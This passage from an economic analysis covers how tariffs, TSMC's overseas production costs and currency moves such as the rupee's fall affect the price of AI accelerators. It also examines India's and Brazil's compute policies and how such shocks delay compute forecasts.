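Production in Taiwan costs about 32 cents per dollar of revenue, so a loss of 2 points of margin implies that overseas production costs about 60 percent more if it brings in a tenth of revenue, or about 30 percent more if it brings in a fifth. These figures include the cost of starting up new plants, and some of the factories are in Japan, so they don't show that Chang was right about Arizona. But they are hard to reconcile with a gap of less than 10 percent unless TechInsights' estimate leaves out much of the cost of a factory that is not yet running at full capacity.

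### Who pays for it

Customers pay some of the difference, though the amount may vary between them. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more. She considered the premium worth paying for a more reliable supply.

The premium is tiny for an AI accelerator. The two processor dies in a B200 cost about $900, so a premium of 5 to 20 percent adds $45 to $180, or at most about half a percent of a $35,000 price, which Nvidia could easily absorb.

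TSMC's shareholders bear another part of the cost. The company's 2026 revenue is on course for about $176 billion, so losing 2 points of margin would cost $3.5 billion a year, and losing 3 to 4 points would cost $5.3 billion to $7 billion. By TSMC's rule for exchange rates, a loss of 3 to 4 points is equivalent to the effect of a 7.5 to 10 percent rise in the Taiwan dollar. TSMC can afford this with a gross margin of around 66 percent. It told investors in October that it would work with customers and suppliers to manage the effect, which could include raising prices.

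American taxpayers also contribute through grants and the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories. CSIS's estimates account for existing subsidies, so the full cost difference is larger than the part TSMC and its customers pay.

An American factory costs more to run than an Asian one for as long as it operates. Labor costs in the United States are two to four times those in Asia, according to CSIS, and TSMC must also recover what it spent on the building. If the United States never imposes the broad chip tariff, or a later president ends it by proclamation, the import quota becomes worthless but TSMC still bears the higher costs. The gap may narrow as Arizona production grows and suppliers move nearby, but TSMC forecasts a larger loss of margin in the years ahead because a bigger share of its production will be outside Taiwan.

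### Packaging and security of supply

The main benefit is a supply of advanced processors that a war or an earthquake in Taiwan would not stop. CSIS projects that the United States could make nearly 30 percent of the world's advanced logic chips by 2032, though this depends partly on further subsidies.

Packaging limits the benefit of making AI accelerators in Arizona. When Nvidia and TSMC began making Blackwell processors there in October 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The chips therefore cross the Pacific twice and can be subject to a US tariff when they return. If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona factory could keep producing processors, but nobody could turn them into finished accelerators in large numbers until packaging was available elsewhere.

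Several companies plan to package chips in the United States. Amkor, an American packaging company, chose Peoria, Arizona, for a plant that would cost about $2 billion (Jue, 2024, *Amkor Signs Preliminary Memorandum of Terms with U.S Dept. of Commerce*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Amkor Technology* said the project would allow companies to make chips from start to finish in the United States. Amkor has since raised the planned investment to $7 billion and aims to begin production in early 2028. TSMC's latest $100 billion investment also includes packaging plants, but Wei gave no opening dates.

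Even then, most of the memory would come from Korea, and TSMC would still introduce its newest technology in Taiwan. The company plans 13 advanced wafer and packaging factories there over the next several years, compared with five or six overseas.

Suppose a cutoff would cost the United States $2 trillion, as in the earlier tariff example, and has a 1 percent chance each year. The expected loss is then $20 billion a year. If the factories cost $7 billion a year more than Taiwanese ones, they would have to prevent at least 35 percent of the damage to pay for themselves. They might do that for cars, phones and military equipment that don't need advanced packaging, but probably not for AI accelerators until the packaging plants open.

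## Buyers who earn in other currencies

A stronger US dollar can make accelerators much more expensive for buyers outside the United States, whereas a stronger Taiwan dollar adds little to the price. If the US dollar rises 10 percent against the rupee, a $35,000 accelerator costs an Indian company the equivalent of $3,500 more at the old exchange rate, because the company pays the whole price in dollars. The increase works much like a tariff, except that no government collects revenue from it. American buyers don't face it.

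**local cost = dollar price × exchange rate × (1 + import duty) + sales tax the buyer cannot recover**

Sellers have little reason to lower their dollar prices when a customer's currency falls against the dollar. Research on dollar invoicing found that dollar prices respond only weakly to exchange rates, and during a shortage another customer will pay the full price.

### One server in two currencies

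The rupee has fallen since early 2025, while the Taiwan dollar has risen slightly. The table shows what a $4 million rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs would cost in each currency before taxes if its US dollar price stayed the same.

| | Early 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupees per dollar | 86.3 | 96.9 | 92.98 |
| Cost in rupees | 345 million | 388 million | 372 million |
| Change since early 2025 | | up 12% | up 8% |
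| Taiwan dollars per US dollar | 32.88 | 31.60 | 31.98 |
| Cost in Taiwan dollars | 131.5 million | 126.4 million | 127.9 million |
| Change since early 2025 | | down 4% | down 3% |

The first rupee rate comes from Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, which converts $3 into about 259 rupees. The second is the rupee's low in May, from Business Today's *The rupee is back near 92 after hitting 96.9 in May* (2026). The third is the rate on December 3, from Bhardwaj's *Rupee trades near record low at Rs 92.98 against US dollar* (2026). The Taiwanese rates are TSMC's quarterly averages, the last for the third quarter of 2026.

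Both buyers would have paid much more for a newer machine. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of Rubin GPUs costs $7.8 million. At that price, the Indian company would have paid 725 million rupees in December, more than twice the cost of the older rack in early 2025. Nearly all of that increase comes from the higher dollar price.

India charges no customs duty on servers. According to Eximoz's trade guide *HSN Code for Computer in India*, this is because the country signed the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, which commits members to zero tariffs on computers. *GST on GPU Imports in India*, by the hardware vendor rawcompute.in, also lists a zero rate for GPU servers, but up to 10 percent for some network equipment.

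Importers owe an 18 percent sales tax, which a company can normally credit against the tax it charges its own customers. On the $4 million rack, the company pays 67 million rupees up front and recovers it later. Buyers with no taxable sales, which may include universities, can't recover the tax, so the rack costs them 439 million rupees. For them, the tax adds more than twice as much to the cost as the rupee's fall since early 2025 has.

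Computing equipment makes up an even larger share of a data center's cost in India than in the United States, probably because construction is cheaper in India. In Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* (2026), Manish Gangwar of the Indian School of Business estimates that a 100-megawatt facility full of Blackwell-class GPUs would cost 265 billion to 390 billion rupees, including 200 billion to 300 billion for servers and networking. If all of that equipment is priced in dollars, a 10 percent rise in the dollar against the rupee adds about 7.5 percent to the project's total cost.

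### India's public budget for compute

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI program, in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. Agrawal (2024), in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*, reported that 45.6 billion rupees of this was for computing, with a target of more than 10,000 GPUs.

Suppose the government had spent the whole compute budget on racks of Nvidia GPUs. The Observation Post's newsletter article *The Hidden Cost of AI for India* (2026) gives the exchange rate around the time of the budget's approval as 83 rupees per dollar.

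| Rupees per dollar | Compute budget in dollars | GPUs at $4 million per rack | GPUs at $7.8 million per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 (spring 2024) | $550 million | 9,900 | 5,100 |
| 96.9 (May 2026) | $471 million | 8,500 | 4,300 |
| 92.98 (December 2026) | $491 million | 8,800 | 4,500 |

The fall in the rupee would have reduced the number of older GPUs the program could buy by about 1,100 by December 2026, but the government chose not to buy GPUs. Instead, it invites private cloud companies to bid an hourly price in rupees, lists the ones that match the lowest bid, and pays part of the bill for startups, researchers and other approved users. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced the first results in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Ten companies offered more than 18,000 GPUs, and the program would pay up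 to 40 percent of users' costs. The lowest bid for the most powerful version of the Nvidia H100 was 170 rupees an hour on demand, or 130 rupees with a one-year reservation.

With this design, the budget covers far more GPU-hours. The average winning bid in the first round was 115.85 rupees, and 40 percent of that is about 46 rupees. At that rate, the compute budget could subsidize nearly a billion GPU-hours, enough to run 22,000 GPUs continuously for five years. The number of GPU-hours doesn't depend on the exchange rate as long as the rupee bids stay the same.

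A table from IndiaAI, the agency that runs the program, lists 45,081 accelerators from 14 companies, including 16,496 H100s, 7,916 H200s and 8,192 B200s. Ministers usually cite more than 38,000. Both figures count accelerators that companies have offered, not those the government has bought or anyone is using.

Use has been far lower. The personal site veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the program had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418. *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), an ANI news story, reported in August that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. That total probably leaves out the largest users, since the language model developer Sarvam AI alone reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or nearly 18 million GPU-hours.

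Sarvam's reported bill was 2.47 billion rupees, of which the program paid 40 percent. The full bill works out to about 139 rupees per GPU-hour, which matches the lowest six-month bid from January 2025, so at least one large customer seems to have been charged the tender price.

Spending has also been slow. By February 9, 2026, IndiaAI had received 4.0 billion rupees, or 3.9 percent of its five-year budget, according to veda.ng. Unspent rupees buy less imported equipment as the currency falls, but judging by these figures, finding users was a bigger problem for the program than the exchange rate.

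### The companies that carry the currency risk

Fixed rupee prices move the exchange-rate risk from the government to the cloud companies. A company that bid in January 2025 and immediately bought its GPUs knew what they would cost in rupees. A company that waited until May 2026 to buy paid 12 percent more in rupees for GPUs at the same dollar price, but could still charge only what it had bid.

Under a similar arrangement for chip factories, the Indian government set aside 760 billion rupees in December 2021, then worth about $10 billion. The dollar has since risen by more than 26 percent against the rupee, so that money is now worth about $8 billion. Business Standard's *Rupee fall may reduce effective incentives for semiconductor projects* (2026) reports that machinery, most of it imported, accounts for nearly 65 percent of a project's cost, and that companies buy much of it in the third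 and fourth years. A senior official told the newspaper that companies, not the government, had to bear the cost of the weaker rupee and had known this from the beginning.

Competition has made things harder for the cloud companies. telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reported that the lowest bid for a B200 fell from 323 rupees an hour in the third round to 290.70 in the fourth. Executives at some qualified bidders doubted that such prices could last. Bidders also complained about rising costs and short contracts, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

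By a rough calculation, the $4 million rack costs $1.27 per GPU-hour over five years of continuous use, not counting electricity or the building. At 86.3 rupees per dollar and a price of 323 rupees, a company has to rent out each GPU 34 percent of the time to recover the hardware cost. The lower bid raises that to 38 percent, and an exchange rate of 92.98 raises it further to 41 percent. Going by the reported figures, users were running only 22 percent of the committed GPUs. Many of those were older and cheaper than B200s, and some companies may not have bought all the GPUs they committed, but low use looks like a greater threat to these companies than the rupee's fall.

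In October 2026, officials described two remedies to Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Under one, the government will buy five years of time on the next 10,000 GPUs from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. If the government buys every hour of those five years, it would spend about 50 billion rupees at the average bid of 115 rupees per GPU-hour, more than the program's original compute budget. Users' payments would presumably cover part of this.

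The other remedy is to let the companies sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates. Officials wanted to keep the companies profitable until Indian demand grows, but foreign sales would also protect them from the exchange rate. When the rupee falls, a company that pays for GPUs in dollars also earns more rupees from its dollar sales.

Private orders are now much larger than the public program. Yotta Data Services, which offered 17,408 of the accelerators in IndiaAI's table, plans to order 50,000 Rubin GPUs and 45,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). At Morgan Stanley's estimated price, the Rubin GPUs alone would cost about $5.4 billion. Each one-rupee rise in the dollar would add about 5.4 billion rupees to that cost, more than IndiaAI had received from the government by February.

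### Hedging and its limits

A company that expects to pay in dollars can fix the exchange rate in advance with a forward contract, an agreement to buy dollars on a later date at a set price. Interest rates largely determine that price:

**forward rate = today's rate × (1 + local interest rate) ÷ (1 + dollar interest rate)**

If one-year interest rates were 6 percent in India and 4 percent in the United States, the forward rate would be 92.98 × 1.06 ÷ 1.04, or about 94.8 rupees. Hedging the $4 million rack for a year would cost about 7 million rupees, or 2 percent of its price. Bhardwaj reports that Axis Bank Research expects a rate of 97.50 to 99.50 by June 2027, and the hedge would seem cheap to a buyer who believed that forecast.

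But a forward contract can lock in a bad rate. A buyer who fixed a rate of 96.9 in May 2026 for delivery in December would have paid 388 million rupees for the rack, 16 million more than one who had waited. The contract may still have made sense for a company with a fixed budget, since it couldn't know that the rupee would recover.

The shortage makes hedging harder, because the buyer needs to know how many dollars it will owe and when. If the GPUs arrive six months late, the buyer has to extend the hedge at a new price. If the supplier raises its dollar price, the hedge doesn't cover the increase. A company that hedged $4 million and then needed the $7.8 million rack would have to buy the other $3.8 million at the exchange rate at that time.

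### Renting abroad or buying early

A startup can rent computing power from a foreign cloud company instead of buying hardware. This replaces one large dollar payment with many small ones, and the startup can stop when it no longer needs the service, but the currency risk remains if the price is in dollars. The Observation Post calculates that a service with an unchanged dollar price became 15.5 percent more expensive for Indian customers in the two years to May 2026, as the exchange rate went from 83 to 95.88 rupees to the dollar.

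Foreign rental prices also help explain the appeal of India's program. Outlook Business puts the top of the global range at $3 an hour. At that constant dollar price, the cost of an imported GPU-hour rose from 259 rupees in early 2025 to 279 in December 2026. A user with a fixed rupee price from an Indian provider would have avoided that increase. Prices could still rise at the next tender if the rupee stays weak.

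India is also considering rules for leasing GPUs. A draft described by TaxGuru would cover servers, storage units and complete racks. Leasing would reduce a company's upfront payment, but a lease priced in dollars would still expose the company to exchange rate changes.

Buying early protects against both a weaker currency and a higher dollar price, but the buyer loses money while the equipment sits idle. As in the earlier tariff example, buying a rack six months too soon costs about 14 percent of its price. Axis Bank Research's forecast implies that waiting from December until June would cost 5 to 7 percent through the exchange rate, which isn't enough to justify an idle rack. If the dollar price also rises by the 15 percent that Nvidia has reportedly told customers to expect, waiting would cost more than 20 percent, and buying early would make sense.

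### Waiving import taxes in Brazil

A government can offset a weak currency by removing taxes on imported equipment. If taxes that the buyer can't recover come to 20 percent, waiving them cancels a 20 percent rise in the dollar. But a government can do this only once. India already charges no duty on servers, so it has little left to waive except the sales tax.

Brazil had more room to cut taxes. Law 15,504, which took effect in September 2026, created a special tax regime for data centers called Redata. It suspends import tax, a tax on industrial products and two federal social contributions, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The bill that became the law provided for a five-year suspension that would become a permanent zero rate once a company had installed the equipment and met its commitments, according to Bloomberg Tax's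 *Brazil Lower House Approves Bill on Tax Incentive for Data Processing Centers* (2026).

Those commitments add costs, since companies must reserve at least 10 percent of their processing capacity for the domestic market, use only renewable energy, meet water standards and spend money on research. *Brazil Approves R$7 Billion Tax Breaks to Lure Global Data Centre Investments* puts the expected loss of tax revenue at 5.2 billion reais in 2026 and about 1 billion in each of the next two years. The estimate drops after 2026 because a wider tax reform is due to reduce the value of the exemption. The actual 2026 loss will probably be well below the estimate, since the law came with less than four months of the year left.

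Before then, a company that had ordered servers couldn't be sure whether it would owe the taxes when the servers arrived. The government had introduced the tax break in September 2025 through a temporary measure, and Capacity's *What is ReData?* (2026) reported that the lower house approved the permanent version only hours before the temporary one was due to expire in February. The Senate didn't pass it until September 1.

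Some of that uncertainty remains. Startupi's *Redata* (2026) notes that Congress left the final rules to the executive branch. The law firm Felsberg Advogados explains that, under the temporary measure, the import tax waiver covered only goods with no Brazilian equivalent or goods made in the Manaus Free Trade Zone, and that the government had to list the eligible products. Brazil's states also charge a sales tax, ICMS. *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026), from the technology industry association Brasscom, says a state initiative could cut that tax by up to 90 percent on data center equipment. Without that cut, buyers may still owe substantial tax even with the federal waiver.

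### When access matters more than price

Even a buyer with enough money may be unable to get the computing it needs. In October 2026 a senior Indian official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that the country's AI companies had funding but were struggling to find chips, memory and power.

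Both accounts can be true, because only approved applicants can use the subsidized GPUs, and a startup that needs hundreds of new GPUs in one place gets little help from older ones spread among 14 providers. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warned in 2025 that the eligibility rules would leave some of the program's capacity unused, according to veda.ng. If those rules are the main cause of the unused capacity, simpler applications would provide more computing than a larger subsidy or a stronger rupee.

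US export controls restrict Chinese buyers much more than exchange rates do. A stronger yuan would make an H200 cheaper for a Chinese company, but the sale would still need permission from the US and Chinese governments. Neither hedging nor a tax waiver would remove that requirement. A Chinese company may be able to rent accelerators in another country, where its access depends on US rules and the cloud provider's policies as well as the price.

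## Do tariffs and exchange rates belong in compute forecasts?

Forecasters usually predict AI compute from how many chips factories can make or how much money companies will spend. The first three forecasts described below do not list tariffs or exchange rates among their main inputs. Leaving them out makes little difference for the largest training runs. CCIA estimates that a wider chip tariff would make data centers 15.6 percent more expensive. If companies kept to their planned budgets, training runs would then reach any given size about a month later than without the tariff. The effect on a forecast for a single country can be larger.

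### Three ways to forecast compute

The most direct method starts with money. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects each year's largest training run from three quantities:

**largest training run = spending on the cluster × computing power per dollar × length of the run**

Spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI expects computing power per dollar to grow by 30 percent a year and the length of a training run to grow by 13 percent a year from 100 days. In its middle scenario, training compute grows 4.6 times a year and the largest cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion. Epoch AI then uses three more inputs, covering the number of models and how compute is spread among them, to estimate how many models will exceed a given number of FLOP.

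In this model, a tariff would lower computing power per dollar. The model's starting price for an Nvidia H100, including its share of the server and network, is between $24,000 and $48,000. A 25 percent tariff would add much less to the price than the difference between those two figures.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, bases its projections on chip production. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and measures compute in H100 equivalents. It expects the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from higher production. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit production. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The leading AI company also increases its share of the stock, so the forecast projects that its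 compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. Trade policy enters the forecast through export controls, which make chips harder for China's four largest technology companies to get and are one reason their share is expected to fall from 9 to 8 percent.

A third forecast, by Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, averages the 6.3-fold yearly growth they find in past training compute with Dean's 3.4, giving Dean's figure three times the weight, for an average of 4.1. But they apply the 3.4 to all AI computing, whereas Dean gives it only for the leading company. Using Dean's world figure of 2.25 would lower the average to 3.3 and total compute in 2028 by about 60 percent. No tariff now under discussion would change the forecast that much.

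In April 2025, the month the United States began charging tariffs on goods from most countries, Dean predicted a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then. The match is partly luck, because Dean started from a higher figure for 2024 and expected slower growth than the tripling Epoch AI found. It is also little evidence of whether forecasters can safely ignore tariffs, since servers were exempt from most of them that year.

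In the newest figures, the largest training runs are growing much faster than the supply of chips. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, which together imply that compute grows about 5.2 times a year. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

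Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which updates Dean's work for a scenario about Europe, projects a further slowdown in world compute growth, from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031. The main cause in the forecast is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's only if their share of it rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow to roughly the world's rate, so a given price increase would delay them for longer.

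### From chip prices to a training budget

A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over their working life. Suppose it trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 GPUs, which cost about $5.6 billion at $4 million per rack of 72. The run uses up $304 million of the chips' value if they last five years, or $507 million if they last three.

Electricity costs much less. Dean estimates a peak of 1,700 watts of data center power for each GPU of this generation. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the whole run costs about $33 million. A 25 percent tariff on the racks, paid entirely by the buyer, would add $76 million to the five-year figure.

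The final training run is only one part of a lab's computing. Dean guesses that in 2024 the leading lab used 24 percent of its compute for pre-training, the long first stage of making a model, and 16 percent for later training. In the same guess, 20 percent went to generating training data, 4 percent to research experiments and about a third to serving customers. The split is very uncertain. Kumar and Manning cite a different model, from Epoch AI, in which training took 90 percent that year.

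A lab that uses compute for several purposes can protect its most important run when costs rise. On a fixed budget, a 15.6 percent cost increase leaves the lab with 13.5 percent less compute. Under Dean's split, it could keep pre-training at full size by cutting everything else by about 18 percent. The largest training runs, which forecasters watch most closely, might then show no effect, while researchers ran fewer experiments and customers got slower service.

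Because labs also pay salaries, their total costs would rise by a smaller percentage still. If compute made up two-thirds of a lab's budget, a 15.6 percent rise in the price of compute would raise total costs by 10.4 percent. If the lab kept its budget fixed and cut staff and compute by the same percentage, it would lose 9.4 percent of its compute. The two-thirds share is only an illustration, because Epoch AI separates research compute, other compute, staff and remaining costs for a few AI companies but can't isolate staff costs for Anthropic.

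OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a tariff raises their costs only when a cloud company can raise its prices, which may be years after the servers arrive.

### How long a price increase delays compute

Suppose a lasting price increase of *s* applies to all the compute a company buys, and its dollar budget stays on the path it had planned. Each dollar now buys 1 ÷ (1 + *s*) as much compute as before. If compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *m* months it has grown by *g* to the power *m*/12. The company is back at its old level when that growth equals 1 + *s*, which gives

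**months of delay = 12 × ln(1 + s) ÷ ln(g)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a share *L* of capacity disappears instead, 1 ÷ (1 − *L*) replaces 1 + *s*. For CCIA's estimate that the United States would lose 20 percent of its planned capacity, that is 1.25.

| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | Delay if costs rise 15.6% | Delay if capacity falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Frontier training compute since 2020 | 1.1 months | 1.7 months |
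| 4× | OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |
| 2.5× | Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 1.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 2× | A slower world, for comparison | 2.5 months | 3.9 months |
| 1.49× | What a flat budget buys as chips improve | 4.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 1.25× | World compute by 2031, in Europe 2031's forecast | 7.8 months | 12 months |

Compute keeps growing at the old rate but from a lower level, so the delay is the same number of months for every later milestone.

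The row for a flat budget is the most relevant for universities and public programs. The same tariff delays a university with a flat budget four times as long as a frontier lab, because the university has to wait for better chips to catch up, while the lab's spending more than triples each year.

Changes in the Taiwan dollar's exchange rate have little effect on AI compute costs. A 10 percent rise in the currency would add at most 0.3 percent to the cost of a data center if TSMC raised its prices to protect its margin. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would delay a training run by less than a day.

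The full delay takes time to appear because a tariff raises the price of new chips only. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old provide about 60 percent of all compute in use. A year after costs rose by 15.6 percent, installed compute would be about 8 percent below its old path, or 1.1 months behind. The delay would approach the full 1.9 months over the following years.

### What the formula leaves out

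Labs can spend more than they planned, and recently they have. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year. For a lab with a fixed budget and compute growing fourfold a year, that increase would have caused a delay of 2.3 months. But OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI still projected roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

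Borrowing makes budgets even more flexible. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. A 25 percent tariff on all the equipment would add at most $8.6 billion to the cost. Spread over five years at 5.75 percent interest, the rate on most of the debt, that is about $500 million a quarter. Anthropic could probably pay this, since it equals 3 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it is nearly as much as the company's operating loss for that quarter.

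The cloud companies have less spare cash to cover tariffs than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If that happens, they would have to pay for a tariff from savings or new borrowing, so a fixed budget is becoming a more realistic assumption for them.

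Contracts affect when a tariff changes compute costs. Anthropic's leased chips arrive in about 16 batches over slightly more than a year. A tariff that began halfway through would not apply to the racks already delivered, and the contracts would determine who paid the duty on the rest.

The formula also assumes that money limits how much compute a buyer can get. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that nearly $700 billion of capital expenditure by the hyperscalers would still not buy enough compute to meet demand. In such a shortage, a tariff mainly changes who gets the chips, so the global delay could be close to zero.

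A shock that slows growth delays compute far more than one that raises costs once. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 4.3 years to increase a thousandfold. If it grows fourfold a year, it takes 5 years, which is more than eight months longer, and the delay increases with each later milestone.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic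 scale, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the paper forecasts that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

These delays depend heavily on the assumption that compute, not research labor, limits progress in algorithms. The authors call this assumption contestable. If AI systems doing research could improve algorithms without much more compute, the delays would be shorter. The authors checked part of their theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, with some leveling off among the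 largest models. The authors don't consider this result decisive.

A tariff could slow growth if it made investors more cautious. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before committing to the next, so longer waits between stages slow growth. Years of uncertainty about tariffs could lengthen those waits, but the large orders of 2026 suggest this has not happened so far.

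### The forecasts' own errors

The same formula can convert a forecast's error range into months. This table shows how many months fivefold growth takes to get from the bottom of each range to the top.

| Uncertain quantity | Range | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute after one year | Growth of 4× to 6× a year | 3 |
| Training compute after four years | Growth of 4× to 6× a year | 12 |
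| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion to $1 trillion | 26 |
| Largest run that chip supply allows in 2030 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 29 |
| A 15.6% cost increase, for comparison | | 1.1 |

The growth range is Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. The cluster costs come from the cautious and aggressive scenarios in its 2025 forecast. Elsewhere, that forecast describes the uncertainty in investment as a factor of 300, nine times wider than the scenarios imply. The last range comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which estimated how many chips a single training run could use.

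Even the amount of compute in use today is uncertain by more than the tariff's effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if new chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two.

Forecasters should account for a known effect even when their error range is wide. If the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on all servers tomorrow, a forecaster should lower the central estimate for the United States. The case for leaving out a tariff that is only possible is that its effect has to be multiplied by its probability, so a 30 percent chance of a 1.1-month delay becomes an expected delay of about ten days.

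Adding a tariff to a trend can also count it twice. Growth rates measured through 2026 already reflect the tariffs on metals and electrical equipment, the memory shortage and the weak rupee. They reflect almost no tariff on servers, though, so extrapolating them would miss the effect of ending the server exemption.

### World compute and US compute

There is a strong argument for leaving tariffs and ordinary currency moves out of forecasts of total world compute, because chips that American buyers give up can go elsewhere. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tariffs change relative prices but don't stop goods from moving unless importing becomes uneconomical. Europe 2031 makes a similar assumption. In one scenario, it moves data centers from the United States to Europe but leaves the world total unchanged, because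 suppliers are already producing close to their maximum.

World compute could still fall somewhat if suppliers expanded less or chips sat unused. By CCIA's figures, at most 12 percent of the planned US buildout would be canceled outright, and Europe 2031 expects the United States to have a little under 70 percent of world compute. If nobody used the chips from the canceled projects, the world would lose about 8 percent of its new compute, a delay of just over a month at 2.5-fold annual growth. This is a rough upper limit, and the true loss would probably be much smaller, so leaving it out would change a forecast little.

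The largest training runs also have slack in their chip supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that chip production could support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, but the present trend requires runs only 10,000 times as large. The leading companies can also take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that a single frontier run would use only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed computing power while running.

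A forecast of compute located in the United States should include tariffs. When compute moves abroad, the US total loses all of it, even though the world total hardly changes. A 20 percent reduction would delay US compute growth by about three months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Tariff policy is also easier to include in a forecast than most influences on investment, because it has a few distinct outcomes that can be described in advance.

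A possible tariff is probably best treated as a separate scenario. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a tariff that would reduce US capacity by 20 percent. Lowering a single forecast by 8 percent gives the right average but describes neither outcome. Two forecasts, one with the data-center exemption and one without, would be more useful to someone planning power lines or chip factories.

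One reasonable objection is that power shortages and local opposition may matter more than tariffs, and that their effects are just as hard to predict. A forecast of the compute that American companies control needs a much smaller adjustment than a forecast of compute on American soil, because those companies can use data centers abroad.

### Countries that pay in other currencies

Exchange rates matter most for a country with a fixed budget in its own currency. The rupee's fall since early 2025 made servers 8 percent more expensive for Indian buyers by December 2026, and 12 percent more expensive when the rupee was at its low in May. A buyer with a flat rupee budget, whose compute grows only as chips improve, therefore reaches a given amount of compute 2.3 to 3.4 months later.

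Exchange rates are hard to include in a compute forecast because the forecaster has to predict them too. A December forecast that used the May rate would have been too pessimistic. A sensible compromise is to use the current rate, or the forward rate for a later purchase, and show how the result changes if the currency moves 10 percent either way.

Even this refinement is worth making only if the rest of the forecast is fairly precise. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute by electric power but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Measuring by power instead of H100-equivalents therefore more than doubles China's share, while a 10 percent currency move changes what a budget can buy by about a tenth. For China, access to foreign chips also matters more than the yuan's exchange rate.

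### A blockade or an export ban

A blockade of Taiwan would have a far larger effect than any tariff. Taiwan has nearly all of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. CCIA cites Taiwan's economics ministry as saying that Taiwan also makes all US-brand AI servers, presumably including those that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico.

Suppose a blockade stopped the supply of new accelerators for two years and production then resumed where it had left off. Existing data centers would keep working, but the world's compute would stop growing during the blockade, and every later milestone would arrive two years late. Over four years, compute would grow about sixfold instead of 39-fold, ending 84 percent below the forecast. If the factories were destroyed, the delay would be longer, since building a chip factory takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety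 Report 2026*.

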